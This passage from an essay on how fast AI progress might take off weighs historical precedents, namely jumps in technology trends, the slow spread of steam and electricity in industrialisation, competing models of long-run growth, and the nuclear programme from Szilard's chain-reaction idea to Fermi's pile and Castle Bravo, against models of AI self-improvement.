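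The share of total progress made in jumps is a better guide to the chance that AI passes human level during a jump than the annual rate of jumps, because a jump packs a lot of progress into very little time. The temperature record for superconductors rose from 4.2 K in 1911 to 93 K in 1987, and about 65 per cent of that rise came in the last of those 76 years. A temperature picked at random from that range would probably be one that the record passed during the jump, even though a year picked at random would probably miss it. Across all the trends, AI Impacts attributes an average of 14 per cent of total progress to large robust jumps. If AI resembles those trends, that gives it a 14 per cent chance of passing human level during a jump, though this estimate is still too high because of how the researchers chose the cases. If ordinary technologies jump only a quarter as often, as Sempere's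 8 per cent suggests, the chance would be 3 or 4 per cent.

These are sensible starting points for a jump worth a century of earlier progress, but on many measures of AI a jump of that size is close to impossible. If software efficiency triples every year, as some estimates in the previous section suggest, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold improvement and a hundred years is an improvement of about 5 × 10⁴⁷-fold. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model of four months before, but the record had already grown elevenfold in the previous year, so GPT-3 was only seven or eight months ahead of the trend. An overnight gain of three years' progress, or 27-fold, would alarm almost everyone who follows AI. AI Impacts did not count jumps of under ten years, so its results don't show how common jumps of that size are.

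### Does AI belong in the comparison?

Applying these rates to AI assumes that it will develop roughly as other technologies have. Some people reject that comparison. In a discussion of AI Impacts' work, one critic argued that a person can find any pattern in the history of technology by choosing the right case, period and measure. The critic thinks forecasters should reason from the underlying science instead. Before 1945, people could have estimated roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon could be from measurements of atomic masses, but not from the earlier trend in explosives.

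The AI Impacts researcher who answered thought that new inventions usually start out barely useful, though he did not claim this was a law. When an invention is an exception, as nuclear weapons were, people can often see why and ask whether the same reasons apply to AI. The past cases are therefore more useful for identifying what causes jumps than for estimating how often jumps happen. The causes are also the part of the study least affected by how the researchers picked their trends.

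AI might jump ahead of its trend by doing its own research, which no past technology has done, including those in the 38 trends. Sempere accepts that his rates might apply only while people do the research. Computing is the closest precedent, since engineers have long used computers to design better ones. Its progress stayed remarkably smooth through several changes in the underlying technology, but human engineers still did most of the thinking.

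The base rate is therefore most useful for the period before AI takes over its own development, when a jump would have to come from the same sorts of causes as earlier ones. It has little bearing on what happens afterwards. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years of AI progress in the first year after full automation. If that year brought exactly ten years of progress, and someone measured AI only at the start and end of the year, the jump would be nine years by AI Impacts' method, which is too small to count.

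## What industrialisation shows

Industrialisation is a closer match for what people expect of an AI takeoff than the individual technologies AI Impacts studied, because it changed many technologies together and made whole economies grow faster. Whether industrialisation looks sudden depends on the timescale.

Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double each time, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years and the next 600. The third took 200 years and ended in 1765, a few years before James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Output then doubled six more times by 1995, to 64 times its 1765 level. On a chart with linear scales covering the 10,000 years up to 1995, more than 98 per cent of the rise would fall in the last 2.3 per cent of the width, where the line would look almost vertical.

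Someone who lived in Britain from 1760 to 1831 would not have seen output per person grow quickly. It rose by 29 per cent over those 71 years, or less than 0.4 per cent a year, by the estimates that most economic historians now prefer.

### How fast Britain grew

Historians used to think growth had been much faster. The table compares older estimates by the economic historian Charles Feinstein with revised ones by Nicholas Crafts, both from Crafts (2002), *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*. Productivity growth here means growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that remains after allowing for extra workers and equipment.

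| Estimate | Period | Output growth per year | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1761–1800 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Older | 1801–1830 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Older | 1831–1860 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Revised | 1760–1780 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Revised | 1780–1831 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Revised | 1831–1873 | 2.4% | 0.75% |

The older figures show a surge in productivity after 1800 that then fades. In the revised figures, productivity growth rises slowly and doesn't reach 0.75 per cent until after 1831.

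Part of the revision came from better measures of industry. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, found that industrial output had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, later restated the case for slow growth. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, explains that if the economy had grown more slowly, it must have been larger at the start, because historians had hardly changed their estimates of its size in the mid-nineteenth century. In an influential study from 1962, output per person rose by 87 per cent between 1760 and 1831, compared with 29 per cent in Crafts's estimates. His growth rates for total output imply an economy in 1760 about 60 per cent larger than the 1962 study's.

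Overall growth was slow despite the famous inventions because they affected only a small part of the economy at first. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by 0.78 per cent a year between 1780 and 1860. Cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways contributed 0.46 percentage points of this, although the capital invested in them earned only about 6 per cent of national income. Productivity hardly grew in most services other than transport.

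The revision also moved attention to earlier centuries, where historians disagree about when growth began. Broadberry and his co-authors estimated British output per person back to 1270 and found slow but steady growth from the start. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) analysed annual estimates for 1270 to 1913 and found no underlying growth in output per person before the 1660s, then two clear accelerations, one before the industrial revolution and one after it.

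Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to avoid estimating total output so far back. They used English wages and population, which historians can measure better. If the amount of land is fixed, each worker produces less as the number of workers rises, so wages fall. In the simplest version of their model,

*w* = φ − α*l* + *a*,

where *w*, *l* and *a* are the logarithms of the real wage, the workforce and productivity, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. The Black Death provides a way to estimate α, because plague killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to the economy.

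Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population, and wages rose. Wages fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could hardly have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, population and wages began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity didn't grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

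Even the estimated size of the later acceleration depends on their model. They allow land to become less important to production after 1760, because coal and steam supplied energy that had previously come from woods and fields. Without this change, the estimated break in productivity growth in 1810 would be much larger. Two centuries later, researchers with far more data than anyone had at the time still disagree about when growth began and how sharply it accelerated.

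### The slow effects of steam

Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. Crafts cites an estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without the engine. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) calculates how much steam, including railways, added to the growth of output per worker in each period.

| Period | Added by steam, percentage points a year |
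|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam made its largest contribution about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. In 1830, British steam engines provided 160,000 horsepower, no more than waterwheels did, and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Water power was still cheaper for many users. The annual cost of a unit of steam power was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

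The price of steam power fell because engineers learned to use steam at high pressure, which saved a lot of coal. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the century, but textile mills could not use them profitably until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

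These estimates leave out some indirect effects, such as new ways of organising factories around the engine. Crafts thinks including them would strengthen the pattern, because they were probably small before 1850 and larger afterwards.

### The slow and then fast effects of electricity

Electricity took about half as long. Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were running factory machinery about two years later. Yet in 1900 motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The economic historian Paul David compared this with the early years of computers, suggesting that people in 1900 might have said dynamos were visible "everywhere but in the economic statistics" (David, 1989). Motors took roughly another two decades to supply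 half of factory power, according to estimates in David (1990).

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the delay mainly to existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. If an owner replaced the engine with electric motors but each motor still turned a shaft for a group of machines, the factory worked much as before. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Builders could then leave out the heavy overhead shafts, put the factory on one floor and arrange the machines in the order they were used. This usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked.

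Electricity also had to become cheap. After about 1914, large regional power stations cut its price, and in the 1920s companies invested heavily in new factories. The war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, which raised wages and gave employers more reason to save labour. Electric motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

The effect on productivity was abrupt. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Someone in 1915 who used the previous thirty years of productivity figures to judge electricity would have greatly underestimated its effect over the next fifteen years.

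This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations need decades to rearrange their work around a new technology, but it gives less support to the idea that the effects will then arrive at an even pace. It also suggests the delays are getting shorter. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Information technology was already adding 0.68 percentage points to annual American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. However, three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison favours computers because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements and nobody has done the same for steam engines.

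### Growth modes or one accelerating curve

Forecasters who study the whole record of world output disagree about what kind of event industrialisation was, and their views on this affect what they expect next.

Robin Hanson thinks the economy has passed through a series of growth modes, each with its own steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits two million years of estimates with three modes: hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, output grew a few hundredfold in total, and about a hundred times as fast as in the mode before.

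In Hanson's fit, the transition to industry was smoother than the transition to farming, because farming replaced hunting, whereas industry worked alongside farming and made it more productive. His curve puts the start of the industrial phase at about 2020, apparently because it averages over countries that industrialised at very different times.

If the pattern continued, a new mode could appear within the next century and double output in days or weeks. (At 3 per cent growth, output doubles in about 23 years, and a hundredth of that is about 12 weeks.) Hanson says the evidence for this is weak, and it comes from only two transitions. A mode that doubled every 12 weeks would begin as a small part of the economy and grow about 19-fold a year. Without the kind of complementarity that softened the change to industry, it would easily fail Christiano's rule that output should double over four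 years before it doubles in one, and people watching total output would have very little warning.

Other researchers see one process that has been speeding up all along. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. David Roodman, an economist who modelled world output over 12,000 years, writes the growth rate as

*g* = *s* · *y*^*B*,

where *y* is population or output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* is 0, growth stays at one rate. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The economist Michael Kremer found a *B* of about 1 in the history of world population. Roodman, commenting on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, puts it at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC.

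Any value of *B* above 0 implies infinite output at some date, which is impossible, so the curve must fail eventually, but it still has implications for growth before then. Suppose the world returned to the curve today with 3 per cent growth. With *B* at 0.55, output would double in about 19 years, then 13, then 9, then 6, and would become infinite after about 60 years. With *B* at 1, the first three doublings would take about 17, 8 and 4 years, and output would become infinite after about 33. In both cases each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, so the economy would pass through a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. An accelerating curve of this kind therefore predicts a gradual takeoff by Christiano's rule, with decades of rising growth as a warning.

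The main evidence against the curve is that growth has stopped accelerating. World output doubled in the 15 years or so up to 1975 and has taken longer to double since. The usual explanation is that people in rich countries have fewer children, so higher output no longer leads to more researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that output could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in birth rates, unless machines could replace human labour. If AI could do research, higher output could again pay for more researchers, and the loop might restart. But companies can build computers much faster than parents can raise children, so the old value of *B* would be a poor guide to the loop's new speed.

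### What the early data can support

Garfinkel argues that the estimates for early periods are too poor to establish a steady acceleration. The figure for world output in the year 1, for example, could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error of that size hardly matters on a chart of total output, but if researchers estimate that output doubled over the next thousand years, the truth could be anything from no growth to a quadrupling. The average growth rate could then be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate, which is too wide a range to show whether growth was accelerating.

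Garfinkel tests whether *B* is 1 and rejects that value. Roodman replies that this is the wrong question, because growth accelerates for any *B* above 0. His reply answers the statistical test well, but it doesn't make the early figures more reliable. Removing those figures doesn't clearly favour Hanson's growth modes, since some of them count against a smooth acceleration. The remaining evidence is mostly the modern slowdown, which fits growth modes better because steady growth is normal within a mode.

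The English evidence also looks more like a new mode than a smooth curve. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth for more than three centuries, then a fairly clear start around 1600. However, their margin of error is wide enough to include the extremely slow growth that Kremer's population figures imply. England is also only one country, and growth for the whole world might follow a smooth curve even if each country changed abruptly. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past data, though without much confidence.

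### The search for fast doublings

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's rule to the past. The rule can be applied to doublings of any length, so Kokotajlo asked whether world output had ever doubled in n years without first doubling within 4n years. He used the world output estimates on Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and checked each date that had a figure.

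In one of the two apparent cases he found, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. In the other, it seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture, without having earlier doubled within 24,000 years. Records from before 10,000 BC are very sparse, but at the last known growth rate a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

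A third case came close to breaking the rule. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years. However, it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, so the later doubling satisfies the rule. Part of the growth after 1300 was also a recovery, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

Industrialisation is not on the list, and by Christiano's rule it was a gradual takeoff. The time the world economy took to double fell in stages, from 200 years to 100 and then to 40. Britain followed the same pattern. Even by the older estimates, its growth rate rose less than threefold, from one that doubles output in 63 years to one that doubles it in 26.

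The two exceptions deserve less weight than they would in modern data. When figures are thousands of years apart, nobody can tell whether output doubled steadily or in a burst, and a moderate error in one figure could create or remove an exception. The two exceptions do fit Hanson's claim that the change to farming was sharper than the change to industry. Any precedent for a very sudden change in growth has to come from this early part of the record, where the data is worst.

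### What people at the time expected

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo were leading economists who worked in Britain while it was industrialising, but according to Wrigley, none of them expected growth to continue indefinitely.

Smith compared Britain with the Netherlands, which had followed a similar path about a century earlier. In 1800, about 40 per cent of English male workers were in farming, roughly the share of the Dutch workforce in the 1670s. In the same year, 27.5 per cent of the English population lived in towns, compared with 24.7 per cent of the Dutch population in 1600. The Dutch economy had then stopped growing. Smith thought a country could acquire its "full complement of riches", after which profits and wages would be low. He saw the low Dutch interest rates as a sign that Holland was approaching this limit, and expected England to follow. The Netherlands was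 a sensible precedent, but England's economy kept growing.

Malthus and Ricardo reached a similar conclusion from theory. Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Ricardo added that a growing population has to farm poorer land, where each additional worker produces less, and that nature sets this limit. Their reasoning fitted almost every earlier economy, because nearly all fuel, food, clothing and animal power came from plants, and land used for firewood could not also grow wheat.

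Coal removed the limit. By Wrigley's figures, all the plants that could grow in Britain would capture at most as much energy a year as about 40 million tons of coal, and people could use only part of that. In the early nineteenth century, British mines already produced more than 20 million tons a year, seven times as much as continental Europe. By 1913 they produced 287 million. Coal had been replacing wood in one industry after another for generations, so contemporaries could see the change, but they had no theory in which it mattered.

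Someone who had followed the technology might have done better. Steam power in Britain grew from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800, according to figures in Crafts. Continuing that rate of growth gives about 150,000 for 1830, close to the actual 160,000, and about 1 million for 1870, half the actual 2.1 million. A forecast made this way in 1800, when steam had barely affected the economy, would have been roughly right about the amount of steam power for seventy years. But we are choosing steam with hindsight, and historians compiled the figures long afterwards. The forecast also wouldn't have covered the effects of steam power on wages or trade.

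Forecasts of total output would have been worse at the crucial moment. Suppose a forecaster at each date knew how long each earlier doubling in Christiano's list took, and assumed that the next would shorten by the average ratio so far. For example, if the doublings so far took 1,000 years and then 600, the ratio is 0.6, and the forecaster would expect the next to take 360 years.

| Doubling that ended in | Forecast length | Actual length |
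|---|---|---|
| 1765 | 360 years | 200 years |
| 1860 | 89 years | 100 years |
| 1900 | 46 years | 40 years |
| 1940 | 18 years | 40 years |
| 1960 | 21 years | 20 years |
| 1975 | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1995 | 8 years | 20 years |

The forecast made in 1570 puts the end of the next doubling around 1930, about 165 years too late. After that, the method does well until 1900 and again in 1960, then predicts an explosion in growth that didn't come. The test is crude because its first forecast depends on a single ratio and on the doubtful figure for the year 1, and nobody in 1570 had estimates of world output. Still, it suggests that an accelerating curve fits industrialisation much better in hindsight than it would have predicted it, and that a forecaster who trusted the curve because of its later successes would have expected far too much growth by the end of the twentieth century.

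### Where the comparison fails

Steam engines could not design better steam engines. Improvements depended on people, who take twenty years to grow up and often longer to learn a trade, and on knowledge that hardly existed at first. Engineers understood why high pressure saved so much coal only after physicists had worked out the theory of heat, around 1850. Britain also had to build its railways and mills from almost nothing, whereas a new AI model can run on existing computers and reach its users over existing networks on the day of its release. The 80 years that steam took are therefore a poor estimate of how long AI will take, and the delay should be shortest in work that people already do on computers.

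The order of events in industrialisation is more likely to apply to AI than their duration. Steam power grew steadily for decades before it contributed much to any national total. A few industries then changed quickly, and productivity across the whole country rose only later. If AI follows the same order, the earliest signs of a takeoff will appear in measures of the technology and in the few kinds of work that use it most. But people did all the inventing during industrialisation, and an AI that improved itself could bring about the last stage before anyone had collected data on the second.

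Industrialisation also shows that a change that is gradual in the leading country can be faster elsewhere. By Crafts's estimates, which Wrigley cites, countries in continental Europe went from an average income of $400 to $550 (in 1970 dollars) in about a third of the time Britain had taken. They could copy machines that the British had spent decades improving. Before they caught up, however, Britain had a very large lead. In the mid-nineteenth century it produced as much as the rest of the world combined in several key industries, even though its output per person had never grown fast by modern standards.

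## What nuclear weapons show

Christiano and Hanson both accept that nuclear weapons may be an exception to gradual progress. The case is unusually well documented, so we can check who foresaw the jump, how early, and by what reasoning.

### How large the jump was

By Grace's figures, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT for their weight to about twice its power in the thousand years before 1945. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT for their weight. At the old pace of roughly one doubling every 500 years, explosives would have needed more than 5,000 years to reach that level. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits the trend a little differently and gets about 7,000 years. Other reasonable trends still give more than 3,000 years.

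There was no such jump in cost. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and that getting the same energy from an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in 1946. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by then raises the atomic figure to $111,000. These numbers are rough because the price of an additional bomb comes from an anecdote and the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the other parts of a conventional bomb. A much later American plan for 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, so any large saving came after 1945.

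Comparing explosions by energy also overstates the difference in damage. The distance at which a blast knocks down a building grows roughly with the cube root of the blast's energy, so an explosion of 20,000 tons flattens about 740 times as much ground as an explosion of one ton.

American bombers had already destroyed cities without nuclear weapons. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 of them dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The fires burned about 16 square miles and killed roughly 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed between four and five square miles, and estimates of the deaths by the end of that year run from about 70,000 to 140,000. The damage from a single raid therefore did not jump. The largest change was that one aircraft could now do what had taken hundreds. The Hiroshima bomb also destroyed about 100 times as much area per ton of bombs carried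 as the Tokyo raid, though this difference was far smaller than the difference in energy.

This fits the pattern that jumps are rarer on measures many people are paid to improve. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that people care more about the cost of an explosion than its energy per kilogram. But a government that tracked only the cost of explosives would have had no warning that a single bomber could destroy a city.

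### Rutherford and Szilard, 1933

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that hopes of releasing atomic energy were "moonshine", as the Ashburton Guardian reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933). Accounts of his exact words differ. In one version he was speaking only of the means and knowledge then available, and in another he thought scientists would probably never control atomic energy for commercial use. His view fitted the experiments he knew, in which physicists fired charged particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, and the rare hits released far less energy than the apparatus used.

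Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London and thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going by itself.

Szilard did not know of any such element. He suspected beryllium, but only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to pay someone to test all 92 elements, but other physicists had no enthusiasm for the idea. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls the details of Szilard's 1934 patent a confused mess. The patent's main example is a chain in which each reaction causes only one more, and it relies on a particle made of two neutrons that nobody had observed. Szilard also proposed a reaction that would multiply, but it absorbs energy instead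 of releasing it.

Wellerstein thinks physicists had good reason to dismiss Szilard's idea before 1938. One reader objected that Rutherford had proposed such multiple neutrons in 1920, so the idea was less eccentric than it now looks. Either way, Szilard had described the conditions for a chain reaction without any evidence that they existed. He turned out to be right and Rutherford wrong, but nobody in 1933 could have given a well-founded probability that a chain reaction was possible.

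### From fission to a bomb, 1938–1940

The missing evidence came at the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced a much lighter element. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they named fission. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it. Szilard saw at once that uranium might be the element he had been looking for.

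Fermi was more doubtful. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that he first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if it might kill them. The two men had the same evidence and disagreed mainly about how seriously to take the number. Within months, groups in New York and Paris had measured that each fission released more than one neutron, and the question became whether enough of those neutrons would split other nuclei.

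*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) explains why many physicists still thought a bomb impossible. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to start in a plain block of the metal. Slowing the neutrons might make a chain reaction possible, but each generation of fissions would then take about a ten-thousandth of a second. The uranium would heat up, burst its container and expand, stopping the reaction after it had released about as much energy as ordinary explosives.

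Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, asked what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. The reaction would work without slowing the neutrons, so it could grow about 25,000 times as fast as one with slowed neutrons and release much of its energy before the metal flew apart. A sphere can sustain the reaction if it produces neutrons faster than they escape. They calculated that this required a radius of only 2.1 centimetres, or about 600 grams of metal. They estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

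*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) puts the true critical mass at about 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had assumed that neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than they do. That made their critical radius about four times too small and, because mass depends on the cube of the radius, their critical mass more than 70 times too small. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is harsher about the inputs, noting that the assumed tendency to fission was twenty times the value known in 1940. Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still calls the analysis fundamentally sound. Both judgements can be right, because Frisch and Peierls were badly wrong about how much uranium a bomb needed but right that a bomb was possible and would destroy the centre of a city.

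The error also made the project look much easier. Frisch and Peierls imagined a plant with 100,000 separating tubes that would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms would take 15 months. In a passage reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, they told the British government that they could not reliably estimate the cost, but that it was "certainly not prohibitive".

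A few people therefore had a specific and roughly correct forecast five years before Hiroshima. Almost everyone else was surprised, because the governments involved kept the work secret. Investors and armies did not fund weaker versions first, although Christiano's argument implies that they would. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests this was because such bombs were already worth building by the time anyone discovered they were possible. If so, much of the suddenness came from people not knowing earlier that the bombs were possible.

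### How Fermi forecast criticality

By 1942 Fermi was leading construction of the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. His group stacked layers of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside them. The graphite slowed the neutrons, so more of them split uranium-235 before uranium-238 could absorb them.

The outcome depended on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself, which physicists call criticality. Below 1, each chain dies out, but it produces extra neutrons first. One neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and so on, which gives a total of

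1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

The total is 10 neutrons if *k* is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. A chart of the neutron count therefore rises ever more steeply, and it is hard to tell by eye where it will become infinite. The inverse of the count is much easier to use because it is proportional to 1 − *k* and so falls to zero at the critical size.

Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own, so the pile supplied its own starting neutrons. Every night the group left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. Fermi (1952) reports the counts in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*. If a pile's materials would only just sustain a reaction at infinite size, the count still rises as the pile gets larger, in proportion to the square of its radius *R*. To allow for this, Fermi used *R*² divided by the count *A*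 instead of 1/*A*.

| Layers completed | 15 | 29 | 36 | 45 | 51 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count per minute, *A* | 42 | 221 | 470 | 1,360 | 4,400 | 12,400 |
| *R*²/*A* (*R* in centimetres) | 390 | 229 | 149 | 70 | 25 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56, which is about where Fermi put the critical size. Earlier forecasts would have been less accurate, because the real curve bends. A line through the points for layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, and a line through those for layers 45 and 51 reaches zero at layer 54. Both forecasts would have put criticality too early, which is the safer direction for an error.

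Well before the critical layer, the group put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. They took the strips out once a day to measure how close the pile was to going critical. They stopped at layer 57, where *k* was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed.

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team withdrew the last cadmium strip in stages. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that before the final step Fermi correctly predicted that the neutron count would climb without levelling off. In a recollection reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi called the event "not spectacular".

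The rise was slow because a small share of the neutrons from fission appear seconds or more later. With *k* barely above 1, the reaction could not grow without these late neutrons, and its intensity doubled only about once a minute. If *k* had been more than about 0.65 per cent above 1, the neutrons released immediately would have been enough on their own, and the reaction would have grown too quickly to control by hand. Fermi knew this and stayed far below that point.

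The pile crossed a threshold without any jump in power, producing about half a watt that day and 200 watts in a test ten days later. A bomb's power comes from the energy stored in nuclei and from neutron generations that last billionths of a second. AI Impacts likewise attributes the jump in explosives to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction. A threshold in AI research would not by itself imply a sudden takeoff either.

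Fermi could forecast criticality because he knew the law that connected the neutron count to *k*, and he could measure the count while *k* was still safely below 1. The same process was already happening on a small scale, so each layer gave him information about the next. He could also put the cadmium back and stop for as long as he liked. His estimate of the materials' multiplication factor, from earlier and smaller test piles, had been only about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. In case the reaction fell short, he had still planned a larger pile and built it inside a rubberised tent from which the group could pump out the air.

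### Ignition, Trinity and Castle Bravo

For other firsts in the nuclear programme, people could not approach the danger in small steps. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might start fusion in the air's nitrogen and set fire to the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the first test.

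They compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which radiation would carry heat away. A fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Because nobody knew how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, they assumed an implausibly high reaction rate, and the losses were still larger. The ratio of loss to gain shrank as the temperature rose, but it never fell below about 1.6, and it reached that minimum only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs then planned could produce in enough air. The argument therefore required only an upper limit on the reaction rate, not its exact value. But they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and they recommended further work.

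The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. It showed that this bomb did not ignite the atmosphere, but it was a weak check on how confident the physicists should have been. If the true chance of disaster had been one in a hundred, the test would almost certainly have gone just as well.

Physicists at Trinity also bet a dollar each on the strength of the explosion. Norman Ramsey chose zero. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, chose 300 tons of TNT, Bethe 8,000 and Teller 45,000. The result was about 20,000 tons, and Rabi won with 18,000, which he reportedly chose because he came late and it was the only number left. The pool probably exaggerates their uncertainty, since people had reasons to pick numbers nobody else had taken. It still suggests they found it much harder to forecast how well the device would work than whether the physics allowed it. Even at Oppenheimer's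 low guess, the device would have released about 60 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, went wrong in another way. The designers expected a yield of about 5 million tons of TNT and got about 15 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would react, but thought lithium-7 would do almost nothing. Lithium-7 also produced tritium when hit by the explosion's very fast neutrons, and the tritium fed the fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

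The factor-of-three error at Bravo was small compared with the spread of the Trinity guesses, but people had planned around the Bravo forecast. The designers had good equations and data from earlier tests, but their list of reactions was incomplete, and repeating the calculation with the same list would not have revealed the mistake. The ignition calculation could fail in the same way, because a safety margin covers errors in the reactions people have considered but not reactions they have missed. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* points out that Fermi could have made a similar mistake if some unknown effect had raised *k* as the reaction grew stronger. He limited that danger by running the pile at very low power.

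### What AI research has in common with the pile

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts Fermi's success with AI. Fermi understood the process before he built the pile, whereas AI researchers are very far from understanding AI that well. The website also argues that disagreement among scientists about where a dangerous threshold lies is a reason for more worry. That is a good argument for caution if there is such a threshold, but it doesn't show that AI has one.

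Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a law for AI research that resembles Fermi's. His equivalent of *k* is

*R*_AI = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The dividing line for *R*_AI is 1, as it is for *r*, the returns to research. In his basic model, more computing power or more staff can speed up progress without changing *R*_AI, so fast progress alone does not show that *R*_AI is above 1.

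The line could also be hard to notice after it has been crossed. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a small improvement grows by at most a factor of *R*_AI in each development cycle. If *R*_AI is 1.1 and a cycle takes six months, the effect would take at least three and a half years to double. If *R*_AI is 2, the effect could double in six months.

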